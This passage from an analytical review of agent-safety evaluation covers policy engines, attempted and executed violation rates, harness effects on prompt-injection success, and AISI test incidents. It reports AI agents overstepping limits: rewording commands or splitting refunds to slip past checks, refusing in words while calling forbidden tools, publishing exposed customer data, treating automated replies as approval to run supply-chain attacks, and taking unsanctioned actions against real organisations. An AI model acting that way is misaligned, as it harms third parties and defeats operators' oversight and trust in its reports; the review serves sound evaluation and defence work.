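where C is the compliance score, A is the score for the final answer, and D measures how closely the calls match the correct run.

The training set had only 300 examples. On two types of task left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. When the researchers gave the tools unfamiliar names, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%, which suggests that the model hadn't just memorised the tools' names. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

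It's unclear how much the checker's score contributed to these gains, because half of the reward came from the answer and the correct run, and the researchers didn't compare the results with training on those alone. On one type of task with nested loops, the model got worse, solving six of seven cases before training and one of seven afterwards. The tools were artificial and the researchers trained only one model, so it's uncertain whether the same approach would teach a larger agent a company's refund policy.

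### Whether to give the model a reason

LeanGuard and TRIAD explain denials so that agents can correct their calls, but *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) argues for withholding the reason. In its design, a model plans a set of tool calls in advance, and separate software schedules them and checks each one before it runs. Each tool has an impact level, such as 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting, and whoever starts the task sets the highest level allowed. If the limit is 1, the software blocks any deletion and tells the model only that the step failed, as it would if the tool had crashed.

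Guerin and Guerin argue that a model can learn a rule's limits from the reasons it is given for a denial. If an agent learns that a command was blocked because its text matched a pattern for deleting files, it can reword the command until the pattern no longer matches. An agent under an attacker's influence could do this systematically. Guerin and Guerin cite work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers defeated twelve defences, with success rates above 90%, by adapting to each defence's observable behaviour. A model has less to adapt to if it can't distinguish a denial from an ordinary failure.

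KAIJU's experiments compare its speed and completion rate with those of a conventional agent, but don't measure whether hiding the reason for a denial prevents attacks or workarounds. Even when the reason is hidden, the model can still learn from which calls succeed. After a failure, KAIJU has a model propose retrying with different arguments, using another tool, or skipping the step. Over several attempts, the model could find a gap in a rule that nobody has explained to it.

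Withholding the reason also hinders honest agents. In the refund example, an agent that receives a generic failure can't tell that the customer's confirmation would solve the problem. KAIJU's execution software also has no way to ask the user. Guerin and Guerin consider this an advantage, citing a conventional agent that found a Python package missing and stopped to ask whether to install it. KAIJU used another method and finished in 31.7 seconds. Skipping the question saved time there, but if a refund requires the customer's consent, the agent can't properly issue it without asking.

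Whether a denial should explain the rule to the agent depends partly on how well the rule captures what the operator wants. If the rule limits total refunds on an order to the amount paid, the explanation can safely include the limit, because any refund within it is acceptable. But a limit of $75 on each refund doesn't cap the total, and explaining it could lead the agent to split a $120 refund into two of $60.

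An operator could therefore explain a denial when the agent can legitimately fix the problem, such as a missing confirmation, and say only "not permitted" when the rule relies on an imperfect sign of danger, such as a pattern in a command. Honest agents would still get most of the benefit of explanations, and the operator would reveal less about the weakest rules. None of these studies tested such a mixed policy, and none compared how often agents got around a rule after bare and explained denials.

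### Whether a check makes the model less careful

A model might rely on an outside check if its context mentions one. For example, a model told in its prompt that software will verify every refund might stop comparing refunds with the policy. None of the experiments described above tests this hypothesis directly.

If knowing about a check makes an agent propose more forbidden calls, the effect would matter most where the check is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes forbidden calls in 2% of tasks and the check misses 10% of them, so a forbidden call runs in 0.2% of tasks. If knowing about the check made the agent propose forbidden calls in 6% of tasks, they would run in 0.6%, which is still below the 2% expected without a check. But a check such as a refund limit doesn't cover misleading messages to customers. If the agent became equally careless about its messages,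 and the share of tasks with a misleading one rose from 2% to 6%, the check would not block any of them.

Some relevant results are inconclusive. The model that judged LeanGuard's conversations against the full written policy found a breach in 5.6% of them when denials came without explanations and 6.5% when they came with explanations. Agents that received explanations knew more about the check, but the difference in breach rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). In the AgentLTL experiments, Qwen3.5-397B followed all of the task description's rules about arguments when nothing was enforced, but only 92.7% of them when the harness issued warnings. The model may have become careless, or the warnings may have confused it or led it to take different steps.

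KAIJU's model isn't told that it is part of a larger system. Guerin and Guerin chose this design because they think execution details don't improve the model's reasoning, not to keep the model from relying on the checks. If such reliance is a real problem, the design might reduce it, but they don't compare KAIJU's model with one that is told about the checks.

To test directly whether knowing about a check makes agents less careful, researchers could give two groups of agents the same model, tasks and check, and tell only one group that the check exists. They would then compare the calls agents in each group propose before their first denial, because the denial message may reveal the check. The tasks would also need rules that the check doesn't enforce, to show whether agents become less careful about those too.

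## Attempted and executed violations

The number of forbidden calls that agents propose can differ greatly from the number that run, and neither has to match what the agents say. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives an example from a simulated pharmaceutical company. The model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it queried clinical data and exported a document, both with forbidden arguments. If a policy engine had blocked both calls, the model would still have refused in words and attempted a violation, but the calls would have done no harm.

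Three measures describe such runs:

- The stated violation rate is the share of runs in which the model's text agrees to do something the policy forbids, or recommends it.
- The attempted violation rate is the share of runs in which the model proposes at least one forbidden tool call, whether or not it runs.
- The executed violation rate is the share of runs in which at least one forbidden call runs and has its effect.

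### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models on requests for restricted data in six regulated fields, such as finance and law. Most of the requests used some manipulative framing. Each request ran without a monitor, with a monitor that only recorded calls, and with one that blocked forbidden calls. Code checked every proposed call against the rules before the monitor acted, so a blocked call still counted as an attempt.

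Models often refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in 266 runs and proposed a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. These numbers may overstate the conflict, because the researchers scored only the last message, after all the calls had finished. A model may have fetched the data and then decided not to reveal it. The figures also include runs with blocking, where a model that wrote "I cannot access these records" may simply have been reporting the denial. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also describes models declining a request after they had already called a retrieval tool, and puts this divergence at 33.6% across seven models.

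An agent can also have a low rate of attempted violations because it does little. With neutral instructions, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of the runs where it made at least one tool call. Attempted violations, like executed ones, therefore have to be read together with benign success.

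### The share of attempts that gets through

Let A be the attempted violation rate, E the executed rate, and s the share of runs with an attempt in which the check lets at least one forbidden call through. Then

E = A × s

If an agent attempts a violation in 20% of runs and the check lets one through in 10% of those, the executed rate is 2%. The executed rate is always the product of the other two rates, as long as all three come from the same runs and use the same definition of a violation.

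It is tempting to treat s as a property of the check, measure it with one model and reuse it for another. But a check usually catches some types of violation better than others, and models differ in which types they attempt. If each run with an attempt contains one type of violation, then

s = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where wᵢ is the share of those runs with type i and mᵢ is the share of type i that the check misses. Changing the model changes the weights even if the check stays the same.

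In the earlier example, the engine's refund limit mistakenly includes delivery charges. In 100 test tasks, 90 customers ask for more than they paid, and 10 ask for their delivery charge back. A careless model proposes all 100 refunds. The engine blocks the 90 and allows the 10, so s is 10%. A more careful model declines the 90 obvious cases but misses the delivery rule, which the engine also fails to enforce. All 10 refunds it proposes run, so s is 100%. The executed rate is 10% for both models, even though the second attempts a tenth as many violations.

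Repeated attempts also raise s. If a check misses 5% of forbidden calls independently, an agent that tries once per run succeeds in 5% of runs, while one that tries ten times succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of runs.

When the rate of attempted violations stays the same, a check that blocks more of them reduces harm, as Cartagena and Teixeira found. They counted a leak when a model made a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its answer. With neutral instructions, blocking calls and redacting personal data from tool results reduced leaks by 6 percentage points for Claude and by 31 for GLM-4.7, which leaked far more often without these measures. The rate of attempted violations didn't change detectably.

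Cartagena and Teixeira interpret the unchanged rate of attempted violations to mean that blocking did not deter the models, but their design made that result almost inevitable. A model learned about the blocking only when the monitor denied a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempted violation. Deterrence could have appeared only in later calls, which this measure does not count.

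### Eight models behind the same check

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) compared eight models with and without a check in a simulated company of 17 agents. Each agent's prompt includes only the data policies its own department would know. In one scenario, an engineering agent records a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent receives the record and puts the fix in an email to customers, because only the engineering department's records show that the project's name is confidential.

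The check, Distributed Sentinel, attaches a signed label to data when it leaves a department. Before another agent sends the data outside, the check queries the original department's records and receives only a yes or no on whether that is allowed. Wu and Gong applied it to decisions the models had already made, so the attempted and executed rates come from the same runs. The counts below correspond to the percentages they report for 160 risky cases.

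| Model | Attempted | Executed with the check | Share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 (13.8%) | 9 (5.6%) | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 (21.2%) | 8 (5.0%) | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 (21.9%) | 6 (3.8%) | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 (40.6%) | 5 (3.1%) | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 (43.1%) | 10 (6.2%) | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 134 (83.8%) | 8 (5.0%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 141 (88.1%) | 7 (4.4%) | 5% |
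| GPT-5.4-mini | 156 (97.5%) | 8 (5.0%) | 5% |

Opus had the lowest attempted rate and the second-highest executed rate. GPT-5.4-mini attempted seven times as many violations as Opus but executed eight, compared with nine for Opus. An operator who measured s with GPT-5.4-mini and applied it to Opus would have expected Opus to execute about one violation.

The new order of the models means little, because the difference between 5 and 10 violations in 160 cases could easily be due to chance. The table does show that the check removed most of the difference between the models, but it probably also blocked some legitimate work. In a separate test of detection, Distributed Sentinel's published precision and accuracy imply that it blocked about 11 of 40 legitimate workflows.

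It's also unclear whether the first column counts tool calls. In a related experiment in the appendix, the software reads the agent's written response to determine whether the agent would proceed. If the main experiment did the same, its "attempts" are closer to stated intentions, which can differ from what a model does with a tool.

### Why more of Opus's violations got through

One explanation is that a careful model avoids the obvious violations, so the ones it still attempts are harder for the check to catch. Opus made only 22 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for its 41% runs from about 21% to 64%, but this doesn't overlap with GPT-5.4-mini's interval of about 2% to 10%. The check let through 8% of the attempts by the other seven models combined. At that rate, nine or more of Opus's 22 would get through less than one time in a thousand, if the cases are independent. Chance could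 explain the smaller differences, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1.

Wu and Gong attribute the remaining violations to the component that identifies sensitive data in an agent's text. They report that most of these violations either combine harmless-looking facts or reveal something through a pattern over time. The text in such cases refers to the data less explicitly, which fits their explanation because a vague reference could mislead both a careful model and the check.

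However, the paper's breakdown by category doesn't support this account. The category rates for Opus add up to about six violations, fewer than the nine that supposedly got past the check. Only one of the six belongs to either of the two kinds that Wu and Gong mention. For GPT-4.1, the rates add up to about 30, compared with 65 in the main table. The two tables must come from different runs, or at least one is wrong, so it's unclear which of Opus's violations the check missed.

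The model's wording might also matter. According to the appendix, the component works from the text the agent writes, so a model that paraphrases more could get more past the check on the same cases. Case-by-case records could separate these explanations by showing whether the same few cases got through for every model.

In the earlier single-agent study by Wu and Gong, s varied even among models that attempted a violation in nearly every risky case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the policy in 54 of 60 risky cases, and the OpenAI models did so in 58 or 59. The original Sentinel missed 16 of Sonnet's 62 total violations, which include those in permitted cases, but only 4 or 5 of about 60 for each OpenAI model. Across all models, 13 of the 37 misses came from permitted cases in which a model took a forbidden action that the designers hadn't anticipated, and Sonnet did this more often than the others.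 Opus broke the policy in 56 of 60 risky cases in this study, so its caution in the multi-agent study isn't a fixed trait.

### Bank transfers with and without blocking

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to separate all three measures. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to make transfers in a simulated bank. The policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. In one condition, the models could only respond in text. In the other two, they had a transfer tool. The software blocked violations in one of these conditions, and in the other it recorded them and let them complete.

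Some requests were plain, while others called the transfer an internal correction, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency, but none were attacks. In the text-only runs, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted or completed a violation with tools, along with Mistral's violations in text.

| Request | Llama with tools | Mistral with tools | Mistral in text |
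|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | none reported |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% | none reported |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Mistral did not comply perfectly in text, contrary to the statement in the abstract that both models did. On the emergency requests, its violation rate was the same in text and with tools.

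For Llama's arithmetic requests, the paper reports that the model attempted violations in 82% of runs with blocking and completed them in 41% of runs without it. These are separate sets of runs, so the difference between the two rates isn't the number blocked and doesn't support the paper's conclusion that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. Nearly every attempted violation should execute when nothing blocks it, so Llama probably attempted violations in only about 41% of the runs without blocking.

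It is unclear why Llama attempted twice as many violations when the software blocked them. The researchers used identical prompts and turned off random sampling, so the first call should normally have been the same in both conditions. But in the paper's example of a $2,000 transfer, the first call was for $1,000 when the software permitted violations and $2,000 when it blocked them. The researchers don't name the model used in this example.

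The sample sizes add to the doubt. The paper reports 50 runs per type of request and condition, but 100 for this comparison. Forty-one runs are 82% of 50 and 41% of 100, so the two percentages could be the same count divided by different totals. The paper doesn't give the counts needed to settle this.

A larger experiment supports the paper's claim that safe text doesn't guarantee safe calls, though the effect was smaller. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that Llama 3.1 70B refused in text, 23% led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. The figure was 29% for Mistral 7B, and the five models ranged from 10% to 52%. The requests in the tool condition also named specific tools to use, so access to tools wasn't the only difference. Both studies used fairly old or small open models,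 so their percentages are a poor guide to current frontier models.

### What a count of blocked calls includes

The number of blocked calls can greatly exceed the number of violations a check prevents. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across two sets of customer-service conversations, or about 850 per set, and many of them were repeats. Sankar and colleagues found that at least 33 forbidden calls ran in one such set without LeanGuard.

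Persistent agents can dominate a count of blocked calls. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under restrictions based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and 675 of 2,051 runs included at least one blocked action. Runs that hit the limit on outgoing network connections averaged 10.5 such denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a system privilege, so counting calls would make the network limit look far more important than counting runs would. Five tasks produced half of all the denials.

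The harness may also leave blocked attempts out of the record. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compares two checks on calls that change data. One keeps blocked calls in the record, but the other removes them, so its count of "attempted" calls includes only those that ran. Even without either check, attempts slightly outnumbered executions because the tools rejected some calls with invalid arguments.

### Whether a blocked attempt is a failure

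*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks it. On this view, the reference monitor should be expected to receive proposals for forbidden actions, just as an operating system should be expected to receive disallowed system calls from hostile programs. The paper explicitly sets aside the problem of deceptive models.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley argue that counting only outcomes hides a tendency to break rules, which could cause harm wherever the check fails or doesn't apply. In one run of Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, for example, the model recognised a manipulative prompt and wrote that it should not help to bypass security. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could decide whether the user had permission, and requested four passwords and keys for a live system. The monitor blocked the requests, which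 would have succeeded without it.

This argument is strongest when the model knows the rule and the relevant facts. The bank's limit was in the prompt, so a $2,000 transfer is some evidence about how the model treats rules. The marketing agent in the Titan case could not have known that the name was secret, so its attempt is weak evidence that it would willingly break a rule.

Some attempted violations are just steps taken in the wrong order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a policy engine denied 246 calls in 199 customer-service runs, most often because the agent hadn't verified something or obtained consent. The agents still completed the task in 160 of those runs. Not all of these denials are evidence of a dangerous disposition.

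How much attempts matter also depends on how often a call avoids the check. Let q be the share of attempted violations that bypass it, for example because a tool isn't connected to it, and assume that this happens at random. The executed rate becomes

E = A × (s(1 − q) + q)

With Wu and Gong's figures, if no attempts bypass the check (q = 0), the executed rate is 5.6% for Opus and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. If 5% of attempts bypass it, the rates are 6.0% and 9.6%. The rates are equal when q is about 0.7%, and above that Opus has the lower rate. A blocked attempt is not a failure of the deployed agent, but an operator who can't show that nearly every call reaches the check should still prefer a model that attempts fewer violations.

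### Choosing a measure for a decision

| Decision | Measure needed |
|---|---|
| Whether to release an agent in one particular configuration | Executed violations in that configuration |
| Whether to change the model behind an existing check | Executed violations with the new model, since s may change |
| Whether to remove a check, or use the model where there is none | Attempted violations, preferably from runs without the check |
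| Which part of a check to improve | The share let through for each type of violation |
| Whether training has made a model more careful | Attempts on tasks where the model has the rule and the facts |
| Whether a chatbot without tools gives acceptable advice | Stated violations |

A single set of runs can provide A, s and E if the harness logs each proposed call before the check, along with the verdict, and a separate measurement records what took effect. The attempted rate from those runs may not predict what would happen without the check, because a denial can change the agent's later calls. An operator deciding whether to remove a check therefore also needs test runs without it, in a simulated environment where a forbidden call can do no real damage.

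## What tests of the bare model say about the deployed agent

Most published safety scores describe a model by itself. A tester sends the model a prompt and scores the response, and the model has no tools that could change anything. Suppose a shop wants to build its refund agent on a model with good scores of this kind. One argument holds that the scores tell the shop little about the agent. It has three premises:

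- Safety belongs to a configuration, meaning one particular combination of model, harness, tools, permissions and checks.
- A test of the bare model, without the checks and permissions of a deployed product, measures a different configuration.
- The difference between the two results varies by model, so no fixed correction turns one into the other.

If the premises hold, the shop has to test the agent it will run. The order of Wu and Gong's eight models changed when they were put behind one check, which gives the third premise some support. Studies that vary the whole harness allow a broader test.

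### One model in several harnesses

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, write an agent as

S = (M, H, E)

where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment that the agent's actions change, such as a set of files. A model without a tool for writing files can't corrupt one, whatever text it produces. The first premise is therefore partly true by definition. How much the harness matters once the agent has tools that can do harm is a question for experiments.

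*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of three harnesses on 128 workflows, with three runs per workflow. In each workflow, a user makes an ordinary request and the agent reads material containing a planted instruction. GPT-5.4 judged the records. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
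| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2's rate was 42 points lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, although it completed more than 92% of the users' tasks in both. A buyer comparing the models in Nanobot would choose GLM-5.2, but would choose MiniMax M3 after comparing them in either of the other harnesses. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in all three, though only narrowly in Hermes.

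Identifying a risk did not reliably stop an agent from acting on the planted instruction. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a concrete security risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so in at least 46.9% of runs the agent both identified a risk and did what the attacker wanted.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in up to five coding harnesses, using 212 tasks with a built-in risk. Code checked whether the harm occurred, for example by looking for a test secret in the records of the server that would have received it. Each task had a harmless twin, and a task counted towards the safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts, so an agent couldn't score well through incompetence. A task counted as compromised if any of four risky runs did harm, so the compromise rates are higher than the chance of harm in a single run.

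For ten of the eleven models, the highest and lowest rates across harnesses were 6 to 15 percentage points apart. Rates varied much more between models, from 19.8% to 97.7% in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, so changing the model would usually make more difference than changing the harness. The exception was GLM-5.3, whose rate was 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both harnesses. Testing it only in Mini-SWE-agent would not have revealed the higher rate in Codex.

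Even moderate changes can reverse a comparison between two good models. Qwen3.8-Max had a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent (19.8% against 28.7%) but a higher one in Claude Code (33.3% against 20.9%). Each figure comes from about 200 tasks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain either gap.

Feng and colleagues think that standing instructions are part of the reason. Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has fully solved the problem, while Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone with a link download internal support files. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another run with the same instruction, it stopped. Kimi-K3's overall rate was only four points higher in Codex than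 in Mini-SWE-agent, so if the instruction caused GLM-5.3's 49-point increase, it affects the two models very differently.

Feng and colleagues switched off permission checks in Claude Code, and approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex, so these results don't show what a product's checks contribute. The rest of the harness varied, including its instructions, tools and the way it manages the model's context.

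### What a question-and-answer test measures

A bare-model test could measure a different configuration and still be a good substitute for testing the agent. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined this for four common benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it). "Scaffold" is another name for the harness or part of it. In the October 2026 version, the main experiment has 60,112 scored answers from six models. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

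- In the ReAct scaffold, the model could work in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it once.
- In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results.

Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic, both within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%.

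That drop may reflect the test more than the models' safety. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question. The separate calls then answered an open-ended question, and only the final step had the options again. The drop was largest on the truthfulness and bias benchmarks, which are both multiple-choice.

Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-answer formats. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with multiple choice and 53.3% with open answers. Scores were also higher with open answers on the bias benchmark (99.2% versus 94.3%) and on truthfulness (85.0% versus 79.3%), but lower on a general knowledge test (76.2% versus 85.4%). Code extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones, so the scoring method may account for part of each gap. Whatever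 the cause, two of the three scaffolds changed scores by less than the choice of format can.

None of the scaffolds was a policy engine, and none of their tools could do harm. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct records that logged whether they did. The study is good evidence that how a question is worded and routed affects the answer, but it can't show what happens when software denies a tool call.

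### No single correction

In Gringras's results for individual models, map-reduce does not lower every score by 7.3 points, so an operator cannot correct a published figure by subtracting 7.3. The table covers the five models with results on all four benchmarks.

| Model | Direct answers | Change with map-reduce | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 points | 69.7% |
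| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 | 67.9% |

Subtracting the average would predict 77.9% for Opus, about eight points too high, and 59.7% for Llama 4, about eight points too low. Of the five models, Llama 4 scored lowest with direct answers and second highest with map-reduce.

An average across models can hide large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. With ReAct and the critic, no model's overall score moved by more than four points. On these benchmarks, then, the direct score was a reasonable guide for scaffolds that pass on the whole question.

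Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. When Opus is excluded, the pooled drop with map-reduce is 5.6 points. Scoring also needs care, because counting refusals by keyword instead of using a model judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared bare models with agents more directly. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work, and counted a request as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. The DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 2% to 72%. It raised GPT-5.5's rate by 46 points and GPT-5.6-Luna's by 18, but did not change GPT-6-Luna's. The STELLA harness left each model's rate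 unchanged or lowered it by one request.

The good result for GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, only partly held under a more persistent attack, which reworded each request in response to the model's earlier answers. This attack succeeded 2% of the time against the model alone and between 8% and 30% of the time in the five harnesses. Against GPT-5.2, it succeeded 56% of the time without a harness, and the harnesses changed that rate by between −20 and +20 points. Any correction to bare-model results would therefore have to account for the attack as well as the model and harness. Each request changes the success rate by two points, and the persistent attack ran only once, so small differences mean little.

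The harm in this study was a written answer, which a check on tool calls wouldn't stop. Lee and colleagues also don't know which part of each harness caused the changes. Instructions, extra context, tools and repeated calls to the model could all contribute.

The third premise is therefore well supported as a claim about corrections that apply to every model. A correction may still exist for one model in one harness, but finding it requires testing that configuration. Reusing the correction after an update is risky, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the model, instructions, tools or the logic that coordinates them changes.

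### The claim that checks can only reduce harm

A defender of bare-model scores can argue that they set an upper limit on the deployed agent's rate of harm, instead of trying to correct them for the effect of checks. If the bare model does harm in 5% of test runs and a check only blocks actions, the deployed agent should do harm in at most 5%.

This is right under certain conditions. Let P be the set of actions that the model proposes without a check, and X the set of actions that run with one. If the check has no effect on what the model proposes, then

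X ⊆ P

and X does no more harm than P, provided that removing an action never does harm by itself. Usually it doesn't, but there are exceptions. If an agent copies a file to a new folder and then deletes the original, a check that blocks only the copy loses the file.

Adding tools can break the first condition. In a test without tools, P contains only text, while the deployed agent can also issue refunds. A harness can also change the text, as it did for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent. There, a ceiling of 2% would have been too low by a factor of 36.

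Testers can avoid much of this problem by giving the model the deployed agent's tools and instructions and removing only the checks. The ceiling is then more plausible, but denials can still change what the agent does next. The ceiling fails when a check wrongly denies a legitimate call and the agent responds with a harmful action it would not otherwise have taken. It still holds if a workaround only achieves harm that the agent would have done anyway.

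Suppose a share A of runs do harm without the check, and a share s of those still do harm with it. In a further share F of runs, which would have been harmless, the check denies a legitimate call, and in a share w of those the agent then does harm. If nothing else changes, the rate with the check is

D = A × s + F × w

and the ceiling holds only if F × w ≤ A × (1 − s). To take invented numbers, let A be 2%, s 10% and F 20%. The check prevents harm in 1.8% of runs, so the ceiling fails if w is above 9%. For a model that does harm in 20% of runs without the check, w would have to exceed 90%. The ceiling is thus least reliable for the well-behaved models that operators are most likely to choose.

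The experiments on denials described earlier don't estimate w, but two incidents suggest that it isn't always zero. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI similarly lists impossible tasks among the causes of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A wrong denial can also make a task impossible by the permitted route, but neither incident involved a policy engine that blocked legitimate work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

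### Where the bare model still matters

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's policy engine, guard model or sandbox. Anyone can also run an open-weight model such as Llama 4 in their own harness, without those checks. The model's own refusals then matter much more, although someone with the weights can train them away.

Developers also use their own models without the product's safeguards. OpenAI says its research workloads, such as training and evaluation, often lack the protections it applies to outside customers. AISI warns that capable agents may do harm when they exceed their authority in internal research or with privileged access, even if nobody misuses a public product. A test of the public product could be falsely reassuring about these settings.

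Customers who use a model through an API build many other agents, with tools and rules that the model's developer never tested. A result for Claude Code or Codex doesn't cover a refund agent that uses the same model. The bare-model score doesn't establish how safe that agent is either, but the developer can publish it once for everyone, and it gives each customer a starting point.

Testing the bare model also helps show whether a high rate of harm in an agent comes from the model or from the harness, which is why Lee and colleagues advise keeping the base model as a reference. Persistent attacks succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone, which points to the model. Direct requests succeeded only 2% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone but 72% of the time in DrugAgent, which points to the harness.

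### Tests with the safeguards off

Some of the most alarming results of 2026 came from tests in which the testers deliberately removed safeguards. AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

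These figures are evidence that Astra goes beyond its authority more readily than the two older models in this configuration. Some complete attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which systems were in scope. But the figures don't show how often an agent in a product would do the same, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, a possibility AISI considers the main limitation.

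The configuration also determined how approvals were handled. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a product, a person or a guard model could have refused. The two older models never asked, so a change to the approval process might help only with Astra.

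AISI's July incident shows how a rate pooled across models can mislead. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled the developers' classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but AISI traced all 19 actions to two of the seven models. Two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which implies that it accounted for the other nine runs, or 21% of its 43.

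Even the 21% isn't a dependable rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says that the tested configurations aren't commercially available and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Its report still shows that such behaviour is possible on the live internet, which is enough to justify better network limits and monitoring in AISI's own tests.

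A later AISI test measured whether models could take over systems when asked to, rather than their tendency to exceed instructions. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

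Unlike in ordinary use, the models had no safeguards, and the network had no security staff or other response to an intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today.

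AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance beyond this result. A test with the safeguards off can therefore overstate what customers' agents will do and also understate what the same model could do for a skilled attacker.

### A hundredfold drop

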